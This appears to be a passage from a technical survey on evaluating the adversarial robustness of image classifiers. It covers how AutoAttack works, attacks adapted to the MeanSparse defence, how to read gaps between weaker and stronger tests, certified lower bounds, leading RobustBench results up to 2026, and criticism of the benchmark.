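*Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of this screening. It computes the first-order stationary condition, the convergence measure described earlier, and compares white-box with black-box results. Its threshold for that comparison is 0.15. If this is a difference in accuracy, the tool would not flag the two-point discrepancy on the MNIST network, so a tester should also look at the difference itself.

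### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that research groups get comparable results without tuning. Two of the four use AutoPGD, which starts with a step size of 2ε and includes part of the previous move in each new one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

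The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than the worst one inside a fixed ball. At each iteration it treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. Square uses only the network's output scores, trying random changes and keeping those that improve the attack.

The table gives the computation for an image that survives every attack. The last column shows the furthest each attack fell short of the best of the four on any deterministic network in Croce and Hein's main comparison.

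| Attack | Search | Computation | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | 100 forward and backward passes | 89 points |
| AutoPGD, targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | 900 forward and backward passes | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | More than 900 forward and backward passes | 59 points |
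| Square | 5,000 random trials | 5,000 forward passes | 71 points |

The targeted DLR attack is the most reliable of the four attacks, but none is reliable enough to use alone. On a network called k-winners-take-all, FAB caused no errors beyond those the network already made on clean images, while the targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy to 32.3% and Square reduced it to 20.4%. On another network, Square reduced accuracy only to 71.4%, while the targeted DLR attack reduced it to 0.5%.

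Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than ten points in 13 cases. Better step sizes explain only a small part of the drop. Across 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.0% under AutoPGD on cross-entropy and 54.8% under the best standard version of PGD. Switching AutoPGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

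Testing takes a moderate amount of computation when the images are small. Suppose that half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survive, and that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. Testing the surviving images then takes as much computation as about 18 million forward and backward passes, or a sixth of the 110 million needed for 200 epochs of PGD-10 training. Researchers still take shortcuts when networks are large. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and left out FAB, and its results were about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. With 2,500 images and an accuracy near 70%, the sampling error alone is about 0.9 points.

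AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 99 on CIFAR-100. It picks the nine with the highest scores on the clean image, so it can miss a class whose score starts low but rises quickly as the image is perturbed.

Networks with random components need a modified version of AutoAttack, because their gradients change from one run to the next. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and dropped FAB, whose perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. Under this version, one randomised defence had a robust accuracy of 26.3%, compared with the reported 52.8%.

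### Attacks written for one defence

The public leaderboard RobustBench lists AutoAttack accuracy next to the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the two are almost identical. The large network that Gowal and colleagues trained with additional images scores 65.88% under AutoAttack and 65.87% under the strongest known evaluation.

The difference is larger for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to a network after training. When a feature is close to its average, the operation replaces it with the average. The output is constant in that range, which removes gradients the attack could use. The adapted attack substitutes a smoother operation in the backward pass only. The table uses the CIFAR-10 results and those from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

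| Network | AutoAttack, without MeanSparse | AutoAttack, with MeanSparse | Adapted attack, with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to add one to two points to each network's score under AutoAttack, but under the adapted attack all three networks score lower than they did without MeanSparse. AutoAttack already includes a gradient-free attack, Square, but it evidently wasn't strong enough to reveal the problem.

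Gradients from a different network sometimes produce a stronger attack. A defence built from a neural differential equation had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.20% when testers used perturbations computed on the conventional network from which it was derived. For the k-winners-take-all defence, 30 restarts of the Square attack helped reduce accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites attacks adapted to individual defences, to discourage researchers from designing defences around AutoAttack. The leaderboard also excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image, since these features often obstruct gradient attacks without making the network more robust.

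### Reading a large gap

The 70-layer MART network that Gowal and colleagues tested had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 and 60.63% under their stronger attacks. PGD-20 therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 1,045 of the 10,000 test images.

To judge such a gap, it helps to divide it by the number of correctly classified images that the stronger test broke, which gives the share of known failures that the weaker test missed. The MART network's clean accuracy is assumed here to be 90.45%, the value for a smaller network trained with the same method and images.

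| CIFAR-10 network | Weaker test | Stronger test | Gap | Known failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, public version | 47.04% | 44.04% | 3.0 points | 7% |
| Standard training, Gowal and colleagues | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.1 points | 9% |
| MART | 71.08% | 60.63% | 10.5 points | About 35% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 points | 45% |

A gap of about three points between a single PGD attack and a strong ensemble is normal. The lower number is the one to report, but the gap is no particular reason to suspect the training method. With 10,000 images, sampling error can't explain a ten-point gap, and a weaker test that misses a third of the known failures is unfit for comparing methods. Gowal and colleagues attribute the MART result to moderate gradient masking.

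The stronger test changes the number of steps, the restarts, the loss and the targets all at once, so the two accuracies alone don't show why they differ. Comparing accuracy across the five stages can separate the effects of these changes. If accuracy is already near 61% with 200 steps and ten restarts on cross-entropy, the cause was the short search. If it stays near 71% until the loss changes, the cause was the objective.

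MART does provide some robustness despite the gap. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison of smaller networks, MART reached 51.93% under the stronger attacks, compared with 50.80% for standard training. With additional images, the two methods were almost equal, at 58.25% and 58.41%. But comparing the large MART network's 71.08% with the 65.88% of Gowal and colleagues' best network would have led to the wrong choice, because only the second figure came from AutoAttack.

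Agreement between two strong tests is more reassuring. On two public networks, the results of Gowal and colleagues' sequence of attacks and AutoAttack differed by at most 0.06 points. But both rely heavily on AutoPGD, so they could share a weakness.

### Lower bounds from certification

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the ε-ball changes the label the model assigns to an image. The share of test images that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

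The simplest certificates follow ranges of values through the network. In the earlier two-ReLU example, the attacker can change the input by any δ between −r and r. The true logit, 1 + 1.5δ, is then at least 1 − 1.5r. In the wrong logit, the first ReLU is at most 2r + 0.2 and the second is at least zero, so the wrong logit is at most 2r. The prediction is certain to be correct if

$$1-1.5\,r>2r,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r<0.286$$

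The network makes no error until r exceeds 0.8. The certificate underestimates robustness because it combines the lowest true logit, at δ = −r, with a high wrong logit that requires a positive δ. PGD from the clean input overestimates it because it never finds the error.

| Radius r | Certificate | PGD from the clean input | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Proves robustness | Finds no error | Robust |
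| 0.5 | Cannot decide | Finds no error | Robust |
| 0.9 | Cannot decide | Finds no error | Vulnerable |

Training can bring the two bounds close together by favouring networks that are easy to certify. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. Of the 10,000 test images, 3,224 are certainly robust, 6,736 are misclassified either unmodified or under attack, and the other 40 are undecided. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the robust accuracy of another certified network is between 93.32% and 93.96%.

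This precision comes with low accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the certified network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leading adversarially trained networks have more than twice its measured robust accuracy, but no lower bound close to their scores. An exact solver could determine whether a small network is robust on the remaining images, but the solvers that Tjeng and colleagues tested struggled with networks far smaller than the leading ones.

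### The best results in 2026

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. It still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* appeared in June 2026.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. The AutoAttack figure is 1.3 points above the leaderboard's best, but it comes from the team's own test and is not on the leaderboard.

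On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest AutoAttack score among RobustBench's networks is 62.12%. That network also uses MeanSparse, and adapted attacks lowered the scores of the three MeanSparse networks above by 2.2 to 3.1 points, so 62.12% is probably too high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

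The attacks used to train these networks have changed much less than the networks themselves. Wu and colleagues used TRADES with a ten-step attack that maximises the divergence from the network's prediction on the clean input. They took most of their settings from Wang and colleagues, whose TRADES-trained networks rank fifth and tenth on CIFAR-10.

Wu and colleagues credit most of their improvement to data and scale. For a smaller transformer, replacing 90% of each training batch with synthetic images raised accuracy under PGD-40 from 56.85% to 73.77%. They always tested the last checkpoint, so robust overfitting may have lowered the first figure and exaggerated the gain. They then used AutoAttack to measure how model size and training time affected robustness.

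| Transformer | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The leaderboard results for convolutional networks also suggest that a larger network needs more data before its size helps. Without additional images, the best listed result is 58.09%, from a 34-layer network, while two 70-layer networks reach only 57.2% and 57.6%. With 50 million synthetic images, Wang and colleagues' 70-layer network reaches 70.69%. By comparison, a revised divergence loss raised the result for a 28-layer network trained with 20 million synthetic images from 67.31% to 67.73%.

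Better training methods contributed a great deal before large synthetic datasets became common. Among 34-layer networks of the same width, trained without extra images, the listed accuracy rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 58.04% in 2022.

### Criticism of the benchmark

Bunzel's main objection is that papers on robust networks rarely show how much accuracy the networks lose on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on clean images, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50%. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks average 77.94%, and the best ordinary classifier reaches 91.00%.

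These gaps overstate how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary classifiers use different architectures. When Bunzel matched architectures, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 matches use a related architecture instead of the same one, and the average includes many older networks. For Wang and colleagues' 70-layer network, the gap to the related network Bunzel used as a substitute is only 2.1 points. That comparison is also uneven, because the robust network had synthetic images to learn from. Training the same architecture on the same images with and without attacks would better isolate the effect of adversarial training.

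The leaderboard is also ageing. Bunzel found no RobustBench network newer than 2024, and the datasets have not changed for years. A network's rank can also depend on which attack is used to score it. Bunzel ranks the MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 based on its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, whereas RobustBench ranks it second based on the adapted attack.
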